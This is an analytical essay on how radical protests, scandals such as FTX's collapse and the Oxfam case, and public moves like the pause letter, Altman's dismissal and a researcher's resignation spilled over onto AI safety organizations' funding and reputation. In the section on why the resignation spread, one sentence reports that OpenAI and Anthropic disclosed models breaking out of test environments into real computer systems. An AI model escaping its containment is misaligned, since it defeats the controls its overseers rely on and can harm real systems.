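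Suppose an institute receives $6 million a year from one foundation, and a protest by another group makes the foundation 5 percentage points more likely to end the grant. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. Replacing it would take 6,000 new donors giving $50 a year each. Even a popular charity might struggle to find that many, because Friends of the Earth gained sympathy without any detectable rise in people's willingness to donate.

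Having few donors also makes the outcome less predictable. If 1,000 equal donors each have an independent 5% chance of leaving, the institute will almost certainly lose between 3% and 7% of its income. If it has only one donor with a 5% chance of leaving, it will probably lose nothing, but it could lose all its income and have to close, even if the average effect on the public is zero.

The institute can lose access in the same way. A protest outside an AI company might persuade a million people that independent testing is sensible, while the company's managers decide that outside evaluators are a security risk. A poll would then show a positive radical flank effect while the institute lost the access it needs for its work. Public support might eventually lead to a law requiring companies to admit testers, but the institute would have to survive until then.

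But concentrated funding doesn't always hurt moderate groups. Most of the new civil rights money came from elite donors, and AI safety's funders are more like them than like a mass membership. The Ford Foundation changed its priorities within five years. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) describes funders who cut back support for grassroots action when communities demanded resources and power, and moved money to mainstream approaches. If AI safety's funders reacted to a protest the same way, research institutes would quickly gain funding and protest groups would lose it.

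The institutes might lose some of their independence by accepting this money. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, traces a major change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the twentieth century to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. Growth in the NAACP's income would not have revealed that change. An AI safety institute could likewise receive a larger grant after a protest and feel less free to criticize the companies the protesters targeted.

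Radicals also help moderates more when the people in power feel they must concede something to someone, because they may then prefer to deal with the moderates. A government that feels secure can refuse everyone. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on the civil rights movement, takes this condition from the political scientist Devashree Gupta. American leaders in the 1960s faced mass protest and then hundreds of riots. A few dozen people at the doors of an AI company put much less pressure on Congress, so moderate AI safety groups can expect less of this help.

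Donors who are new to AI safety may be the closest match to the white donors of the 1960s. Established grantmakers have known METR or FAR.AI for years and have little to learn about either from another group's blockade. An AI company employee newly rich from a stock-market listing may still be deciding which organizations to trust, so the contrast with more radical groups could affect that choice more, although the employee may also have had to walk past the protesters to get to work.

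## How scandal spreads between organizations, and the collapse of FTX

Protesters act in public, so a donor can usually find out which groups took part. But a scandal reveals conduct that an organization had hidden. A donor who hears about it may wonder what similar organizations are hiding, and most donors have no practical way to check.

### A shared reputation

A *reputation commons* is a reputation shared by organizations that outsiders cannot easily tell apart, so any one of them can damage it for the rest. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that companies in the same industry share one. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King tested the idea on chemical companies.

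The term is an analogy between reputation and a common resource such as a fishery. A crew that overfishes keeps its whole catch but leaves fewer fish for every crew. Similarly, a company that neglects safety keeps the money it saves, but an accident at its plant can damage the reputation of every company that makes similar products. This harm, an externality, arises only if observers judge one company by another's conduct. Observers who could inspect each company separately would have no need to do so.

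After a scandal at one research institute, a donor can reasonably trust the others less. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that 5% or 20% of institutes have a serious hidden problem. The donor then sees a 12.5% chance that any one institute has such a problem. A scandal at one institute is four times as likely if the true rate is 20%, so after a scandal the donor gives the 20% rate an 80% chance, and the estimate for every other institute rises to 17%. Learning that one institute is sound would lower the estimate for the others only to about 11.9%, so a scandal harms the others much more than one institute's good conduct helps them.

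Officials and activists may also penalize a whole industry without believing every member is guilty. The US government couldn't tell which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. Activists angry about conditions in clothing and coffee supply chains singled out famous brands whose suppliers were no worse than their rivals'. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, an executive at another oil company, Amoco, complained of being "painted with the same brush".

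But a scandal can also help an organization's rivals. Customers who abandon one company may buy from another, and a donor who stops funding one institute can give the money to another. Rivals benefit overall only if they gain more support this way than they lose because of the scandal.

### Accidents at chemical plants

On December 3, 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Executives at other chemical companies concluded that the public would blame all of them for any accident. Their American trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which took effect around the end of 1989. Members had to tell people living near their plants about the risks and work with local officials. They gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

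Barnett and King tested whether an accident at one company reduced the share prices of others. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 in which someone was hurt or killed and no other major company news could explain a price change. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they then compared each share price five days after an accident with the price expected from the market's overall movement.

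A company that had an average accident, with three or four injuries, lost about 1.4% of its market value. The loss to other companies in the same line of business depended on the period.

| Period | Loss to other companies from an average accident | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984, before Bhopal | about 0.3% | 4% |
| 1985–1989, after Bhopal | about 1.1% | 17% |
| 1990–2000, after Responsible Care began | negligible | 79% |

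A 1.1% loss is small for one company, but many companies suffered it at once. Ten rivals of equal size would together have lost about eight times as much as a company typically lost from its own accident.

The reduction after 1989 came from accidents at member companies, which did less damage to the rest of the industry than before the program. When another company had an accident, members' share prices were no better protected than those of nonmembers. So a company that paid to take part was mostly protecting its competitors. This makes it hard to explain why companies joined, since each could have stayed out and still benefited. Some scholars suspect that large chemical companies pressured their suppliers to join.

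Earlier studies found that members cut pollution no faster than nonmembers, and the program had no outside auditor. Barnett and King think it worked by keeping the public informed, so that an accident came as less of a surprise. But they didn't measure how much the companies communicated. They inferred it from the pattern of share prices and from what people in the industry said at the time.

The increase after Bhopal is less certain than the table suggests, because little of the data comes from before 1985. To test whether the later decline was instead due to fading memories, Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their analysis, and it explained little.

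If AI safety nonprofits resemble chemical companies, a group that adopts a common standard for disclosing funding and conflicts of interest would mostly help other groups. Each group would then have too little reason to go first, but a funder that supports many of them would have more reason to act. The chemical program also gives that funder reason for caution, because the industry's reputation recovered without clear evidence that its members behaved better.

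### Charities after the Oxfam scandal

Investors can sell a chemical company's shares within minutes, but donors often give out of habit and may care little about the rest of the sector. The best-documented case of how donors react to a scandal is that of Oxfam, a large British aid charity, in 2018. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, Oxfam built up a relief operation there with more than 550 staff, mostly Haitians. In 2011 it investigated reports of misconduct in the operation, including the use of prostitutes on Oxfam property, and seven employees resigned or lost their jobs. Oxfam's report to the charity regulator did not mention that people it was meant to help, including minors, might have been among the victims. The story became a national scandal in Britain in February 2018.

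Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018) reports that Oxfam itself lost as many regular donors in about six months as it would normally lose in a year. Oxfam's director of fundraising had wrongly assumed in March that everyone who was going to react had already done so.

The scandal soon spread to other charities, partly because they had problems of their own. *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* lists Save the Children UK, World Vision and Mercy Corps among the organizations drawn in. A survey reported by Sight Magazine found that more than 120 staff at about 20 leading charities had lost their jobs over sexual misconduct in the previous year. A donor who left one of these charities may have been reacting to what it had done rather than to its association with Oxfam. Journalists who uncover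 one case look for others, and trust across a sector can fall simply because they find some.

The polling firm nfpSynergy found that 60% of Britons had confidence in charities in November 2017 and 54% after the scandal broke. Confidence in aid agencies fell from 40% to 36%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the six-point fall is unlikely to be chance, but the four-point fall could be. The firm concluded that the scandal had not harmed other kinds of charity, and 76% of people still trusted cancer charities. This suggests that people can think worse of "charities" in general without thinking worse of the ones they know. Similarly, a scandal might lower opinion of "AI safety" without changing what people who know METR's work think of METR.

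The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, found almost no change in public trust, although it was comparing 2018 with 2016. *Trust in Charities, 2018* (2018) reports average trust of 5.5 out of 10, down from 5.7. But the Commission had switched from telephone to online interviews, and a telephone survey on the same weekend in February 2018 gave 5.7 again. Trust had already fallen a full point between 2014 and 2016, when there were several other charity scandals, so perhaps the people most easily put off had lost faith before the Oxfam story broke.

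In the same survey, 45% of people said their trust in charities had fallen over the past two years, which doesn't fit well with an unchanged average. Some may have been reporting that they had recently heard bad news, since they could hardly remember the exact rating they would have given in 2016. Of this 45%, 41% (about 18% of the public) said they were giving less as a result.

Records of actual giving show a smaller change. The Charities Aid Foundation's *Numbers of People Giving to Charity Drops for the Third Year* (2019) reported that 69% of Britons gave money or sponsored someone in 2016 and 65% in 2018. This was the third year of decline, so the decline began before the Oxfam story. UK Fundraising's *CAF UK Giving Report shows drop in regular givers for third year* (2019) added that fewer people remembered being asked for money, which could reduce giving even if trust stayed the same.

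An experiment in the Commission's survey also shows that trust and giving are only loosely connected. The researchers showed each of four groups a slightly different poster for an invented charity. Adding a note that the charity was regulated raised the share who trusted it from 38% to 49%, but the share likely to donate stayed at 25%. A chart of where the money went raised those shares to 62% and 38%. People seemed to want information about the particular charity more than assurance about charities in general.

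In Australia, where no local charity was involved, Terence Wood found little sign of a spillover. Writing on the Devpolicy Blog (2018), he compared a survey of over 1,000 people in late 2017 with one of 500 people in March 2018. Trust in Australian aid groups had fallen by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. In case people hadn't made the connection to Oxfam, Wood asked a separate group of 500 a version of the question that named it as an example. Their answers differed significantly from the 2017 answers, but not from those of the other 2018 group. Wood's results therefore rule out a collapse in trust but not a small decline.

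Trust seems to have recovered within about two years. The Charity Commission's *Public trust in charities 2021* (2021) put it at 6.2 in 2020 and 6.4 in 2021, still below the 6.7 of 2014. In Scotland it rose from 6.14 in 2018 to 7.02 in early 2020, according to OSCR's *Building on trust* (2020). The interviews for that report ended just before the first pandemic lockdown, so gratitude for charities' work during the pandemic can't explain the rise. Roberts, writing for nfpSynergy, notes that the number of donors stayed steadier than trust through the 2015 and 2018 scandals.

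### Whether donors leave or switch

Opinion polls can't show whether money moves from one charity to another. Two studies of donations had different results, perhaps because they counted different things as bad news.

*Spillovers in the Charitable Market* (Xu, 2022) used media coverage to identify sudden damage to charities' reputations, and compared mission statements to find similar charities. Donations to the similar charities rose. The effect disappeared when Xu grouped charities by broad sector instead, presumably because donors want to support a particular purpose and look for the closest substitute. On this evidence, a scandal at one AI safety institute could bring money to another that does much the same work.

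*Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015) found that a charity's donations rose and fell with its peers' ratings, which are a milder kind of news than scandal. The study covered 3,413 American charities from 1993 to 2008, including the years when Charity Navigator, a rating website, began to publish scores and display each charity's score beside those of its peers. Donations apparently changed because charities adjusted their fundraising in response to the ratings, not because donors reacted to them. If so, an organization can lose income after a rival's embarrassment because it becomes too cautious to ask for money.

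The most alarming figure comes from a fundraising consultant and is the least reliable. The consultant told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some Scottish cancer charities lost as much as 30% of their donations after a British fundraising company was caught running a fake breast cancer charity in 2003. That is the worst case, and other charities may have lost nothing. By contrast, Minguez studied cancellations at a single charity, found that many of the donors had died, and concluded that scandals elsewhere in the sector were not a major cause.

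These studies suggest that trust in a sector can fall by a few points after a scandal and then recover, and that donations to uninvolved charities usually change little. They mostly concern charities with thousands of small donors, and in each the wrongdoer was another charity. AI safety organizations faced a different problem in 2022, because the wrongdoer was one of their biggest funders.

### The money that disappeared with FTX

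Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, let his trading firm spend customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The FTX Future Fund had opened that February. It supported work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention, and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June and about $160 million by September. Only part of that was for AI safety, but the total was nearly as large as the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024.

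The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but gave no total. Some grantees had already hired people or signed leases because they had been promised money. Prospective applicants who had planned to apply later in the year also lost a likely source of money, but a record of broken promises would not include their losses.

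Organizations that had already received their grants could also lose the money. Under American bankruptcy law, the people managing a failed company's estate can often recover gifts it made in the two years before it filed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. If the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return, the money may belong to its creditors. Nonprofits therefore had to leave their grants unspent or risk having to repay them from other funds.

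| Recipient | Sum from FTX or its foundation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The estate went to court in 2023 to obtain records of the payments |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | The center decided to give the money back |
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | It agreed in 2023 to repay everything it had received in 2022 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality | about $5 million | The estate sought to recover the payments |
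| Anthropic | $500 million, as an investment | The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

Effective Ventures was then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, so only part of its $26.8 million concerned AI safety. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's debate takes place. The Alignment Research Center included the team that later became METR.

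Anthropic received far more from FTX than all the nonprofits in the table combined, but it lost no money in the bankruptcy. FTX had bought shares, which the estate could sell to other investors while Anthropic kept the original $500 million. A nonprofit that had already spent its grant had no comparable asset to sell to repay the estate.

The shortage also spread to groups that had never taken money from FTX. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from affected grantees. It also paused most new funding commitments for work on humanity's long-term future while it decided how much more selective to be. When groups that have lost a donor apply to another funder with a fixed budget, that funder must turn down some projects it would otherwise have funded. An institute rejected for this reason has lost income because of FTX, even if nobody thinks any worse of it.

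### What happened to effective altruism's reputation

Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known example of someone who had set out to get rich to give the money away. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had encouraged him to take that path and later advised the Future Fund. Critics could therefore ask whether the movement's leaders were good judges of people and whether its ideas had helped him justify the fraud, as well as why it had accepted his money.

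Rethink Priorities, a research group that regularly surveys followers of the effective altruism movement, asked them about FTX in the months after it collapsed. Their satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Most still viewed the movement favorably. These results probably understate the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to take the survey.

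Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism for FTX's collapse to change. In a survey of American adults in the spring of 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 7% had heard of effective altruism and that fewer than 3% showed some understanding of the term. Its later surveys found that awareness was still low and that few of the people who knew the term mentioned FTX.

Ordinary polls can hardly measure a change in opinion with so few informed respondents. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 30 who knew what effective altruism was. If 60% of them approved of it before FTX collapsed and 40% approved in a second poll afterwards, the difference could still be due to chance. Surveys from 2024 onward may also reflect the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, which news coverage linked to effective altruism too.

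The few people who knew about the connection probably included many who mattered to AI safety organizations, such as journalists, congressional staff, wealthy donors and students considering a career in the field. But the surveys were about effective altruism, and a congressional aide who distrusted the movement might still have trusted an institute that tested AI models, or might never have associated the institute with the movement.

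### Whether funding recovered

AI safety funding is now much larger than it was when FTX collapsed. The writer Stephen McAleese counted about $46 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Coefficient's own figures are $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient's totals also include security and work to expand the field, so some of the increase between 2023 and 2024 probably comes from counting more kinds of grant, but the growth since 2024 is too large to doubt. In 2025, Coefficient alone committed more than twice as much to AI safety as the Future Fund had committed to all its causes.

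It is harder to establish how far funding fell in between. An answer would need the sums that each funder actually paid for AI safety in 2021, 2022 and 2023, excluding Future Fund promises that were never paid. It would also need to subtract grants that recipients later returned from the total for 2022. Depending on whether these promises and returned grants are counted, 2022 could look like a peak or an ordinary year.

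Two other events make it hard to attribute any fall or recovery in funding to FTX. Shares in Meta, the parent company of Facebook, where Moskovitz made his fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022 before almost tripling in 2023. Coefficient would therefore have had reason to become more selective in late 2022 even if FTX had never existed. Less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people, including some potential donors, began to take advanced AI seriously.

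Growth in funding therefore doesn't rule out lasting harm to trust. If distrust reduced donations by 10% in 2025, Coefficient would have given $390 million without it instead of $351 million, and the published figures would still show funding doubling in a year. Distrust may also have affected Coefficient less than it affected potential donors who were new to AI safety, and those who decided not to give left no record.

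Comparing grantees could roughly separate the effects of lost money from those of lost trust. Groups that FTX had funded lost money directly, and every group faced more competition for the remaining funding. If distrust also mattered, then among groups that FTX had never funded, those with well-known ties to effective altruism should have lost more income than those without. The comparison would have to match groups by size and type of work, and private donors' records would be hard to obtain. It would also have to allow for groups that changed their own behavior, as the charities in Grant and Potoski's study did, by asking for less money or no longer describing themselves as part of the movement.

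Even then, some losses would fit neither category. The Alignment Research Center returned a $1.25 million grant that the FTX estate might never have tried to recover. The center believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, and keeping it might also have damaged the trust of future donors and staff. Its accounts would show a loss of money, but if returning the grant protected its reputation, part of that sum was the cost of avoiding a loss of trust.

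## Public warnings and decisions that changed how the whole field was heard

AI safety groups had no say in what happened at FTX, but people worried about advanced AI also took deliberate steps that changed how audiences saw everyone else who shared the worry. Between 2023 and 2026, they published an open letter asking for a pause, fired the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic, and denounced Anthropic the day before it listed its shares. A few people made each decision, and other organizations had to deal with the results.

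### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

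More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Early versions of the list of signatories included some people who had never signed, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter's premise.

Some of the letter's sharpest critics were worried about AI themselves. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said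 governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing rogue data centers. At a White House briefing on March 30, a reporter read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. The letter contained neither his prediction nor his demand, but it had put the subject in the news that week.

No laboratory paused because of the letter. Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Musk had already set up a company that would compete with OpenAI, which made it easier to question the signatories' motives.

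A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote in April that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and asked for a global summit. In May, US senators asked Altman about a moratorium at a hearing. Rethink Priorities estimated that spring that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. Without a similar poll from before the letter, nobody can tell whether the letter persuaded anyone.

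On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement. In 22 words, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had suggested using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, who had not signed the letter.

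Critics of the letter disliked the statement too, arguing that talk of extinction made the companies look powerful and distracted from present harms. But governments found the statement easier to use than the letter. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the next day that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement in her annual address. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm.

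The timing makes it hard to conclude from the difference in reception that groups should describe the danger and leave out the demand. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement came out, and their joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter had also given politicians two months to get used to the subject, and the same statement might have been laughed at in March.

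The heads of AI companies probably signed because the statement made no demands. Signing therefore committed them to nothing, and all three companies continued to build more powerful models.

### The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They told Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, the night before. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, found out only minutes before the public did. No outside safety organization is known to have influenced the decision.

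The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his part in the dismissal, was among them. On November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

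Two of the four directors had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Georgetown center that employed her, and McCauley had served on the British board of Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and taken a seat on its board, but its representative left in 2021.

The directors gave no examples, so others offered their own explanations for the dismissal. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' devotion to effective altruism, and many news stories presented the dismissal as a fight between the movement and people who wanted to build AI faster. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran the company during the crisis, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, but this did little to change that account. Groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism had to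 answer for a decision they hadn't made. Tallinn publicly concluded that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary governance of this kind.

A later review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board, supported Shear. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the new board had an interest in ending the dispute.

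Giving the directors' side in May 2024, Toner said that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was indirectly at stake, because a board can't supervise safety work properly when it is misinformed about it.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the other directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and relied heavily on material from Murati. Much of the case against Altman therefore came from two OpenAI executives, neither known as a follower of effective altruism. But Sutskever also recalled that, after dismissing Altman, the directors had discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. A suspicious reader could take that as evidence of a plot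 by people worried about safety.

The evidence about motives emerged between four months and two years after audiences had formed their opinions. We don't know how much those opinions harmed other organizations, because nobody surveyed donors or officials about particular safety groups before and after the dismissal. Any harm also shouldn't be blamed on the dismissal alone, since a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier and the press was already criticizing effective altruism.

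The episode also helped some people who wanted regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said it showed why Europe couldn't rely on voluntary agreements with company leaders. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules for the most powerful models, despite earlier resistance from France, Germany and Italy. They had already been working on those rules for months, so the crisis at OpenAI may have given Benifei a good example without changing the result.

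### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's argument was more careful than that phrase. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they thought a rival would go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

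Coxon decided alone, though not in complete secrecy. Nathan Lambert notes in his AI newsletter, Interconnects, that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert also suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups and asked them to spread the news, but offers no proof. Any of several thousand employees could have resigned just as publicly, and the unilateralist's curse can arise in such situations.

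Coxon was making a forecast, not exposing misconduct. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained from a high valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly.

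Coxon's warning gained at least as much credibility from his colleagues' replies as from his own record. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, largely agreed. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also said current models posed little risk, and that the danger would come from AI systems helping to build much more capable successors.

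Anthropic told City AM that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It did not deny that the risks were serious, and said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for companies to jointly slow the release of powerful models.

Politicians responded within two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty.

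The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further and credited the resignation with bringing Cruz together with senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. The article appeared four days after Coxon's post, and senators seldom negotiate a bill of that scope so quickly. If the report is right, most of the work probably began earlier, and Coxon's warning may have sped it up or given the senators a good moment to announce the bill.

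### Why this resignation spread

Other researchers had resigned with much the same message. Lichtenberg and Mills give these figures for their posts on X:

| Resignation | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | over 115 million in about a day |

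X counts views, and one person can view a post many times, so reports that Coxon had reached 100 million *people* were probably overestimates. His audience was still far larger than the others'.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry over data centers. Polls first found majorities opposed to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry had a reason to share bad news about it. But resentment can't be the whole explanation. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and attracted fewer views than Leike had two years before. In July, with the backlash well established, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately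 slowing AI development, and their letter didn't attract comparable attention.

Frightening events over the summer may have mattered more. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic had already suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described this as a bombshell from a company that had just filed to go public. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of protesters marching through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race".

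The timing was also unusually favorable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI briefed reporters on September 8 about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had begun training a much more powerful one. The same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert thinks the coincidence made the resignation look like part of a well-run campaign, though nobody involved had known how far it would spread.

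Some plausible causes came too late to explain the initial surge. In an interview published on the evening of September 9, Coxon revealed the equity he had given up, but his post already had more than 100 million views by then. Hubinger's reply appeared within about a day of the post, so it was partly a cause of the attention and partly a response to it.

Chance may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people take a claim more seriously because they keep encountering it, and then repeat it. A small early advantage, such as a popular account sharing a post at the right time, can grow into an enormous difference in audience. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right than Leike's.

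The views and the senators' statements show a large rise in attention, but not how it affected other organizations. Groups that wanted a ban on superintelligence, such as ControlAI, presumably found it easier to get a hearing once a senator was proposing one. Lambert, who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes lesser AI disasters seriously, thinks the episode was very bad for people with views like his. He expects assimilation, with opponents of regulation dismissing all safety concerns as the delusions of "doomers" and leaving little room for positions between their own and the expectation of extinction. Under contrast, someone who asked only for better security at AI companies would now look more reasonable than before. Opponents did start a campaign against safety groups after the resignation, which lends Lambert's prediction some support, but no survey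 has tested what the public or officials came to think of people in the middle.

### The statement against Anthropic

Ten weeks later, on November 18, 2026, a safety organization published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a rejection of Anthropic, which many people had counted as part of the field. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

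In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, its newsletter said that the center had led the effort (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the center. The difference matters to other groups because a reader of the first version would credit or blame the whole coalition for a step that one organization had initiated.

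According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a competitive advantage, dropping its promises in February to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Similar complaints had circulated within the field for some time. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of an earlier forum post, lists weak governance and secret agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company.

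More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included the leaders of many of the field's campaigning organizations: Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, and the heads of PauseAI and PauseAI US. Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence format in 2023, signed too. So did people who normally oppose all of them, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile P. Torres, a critic of the philosophy behind much of AI safety.

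In 2023, company heads and their critics could agree that extinction was worth preventing, and a politician who quoted the sentence they signed helped anyone working on the problem. The 2026 coalition was also broad, but its signatories agreed about what was wrong with one company and not about what to do next. A signatory who wants a ban on self-improving AI and one who wants no regulation can both object to Anthropic's lobbying. The statement calls that lobbying "self-serving", and opponents of safety laws could easily use that word against any bill Anthropic supports, including one that the Center for AI Safety also likes.

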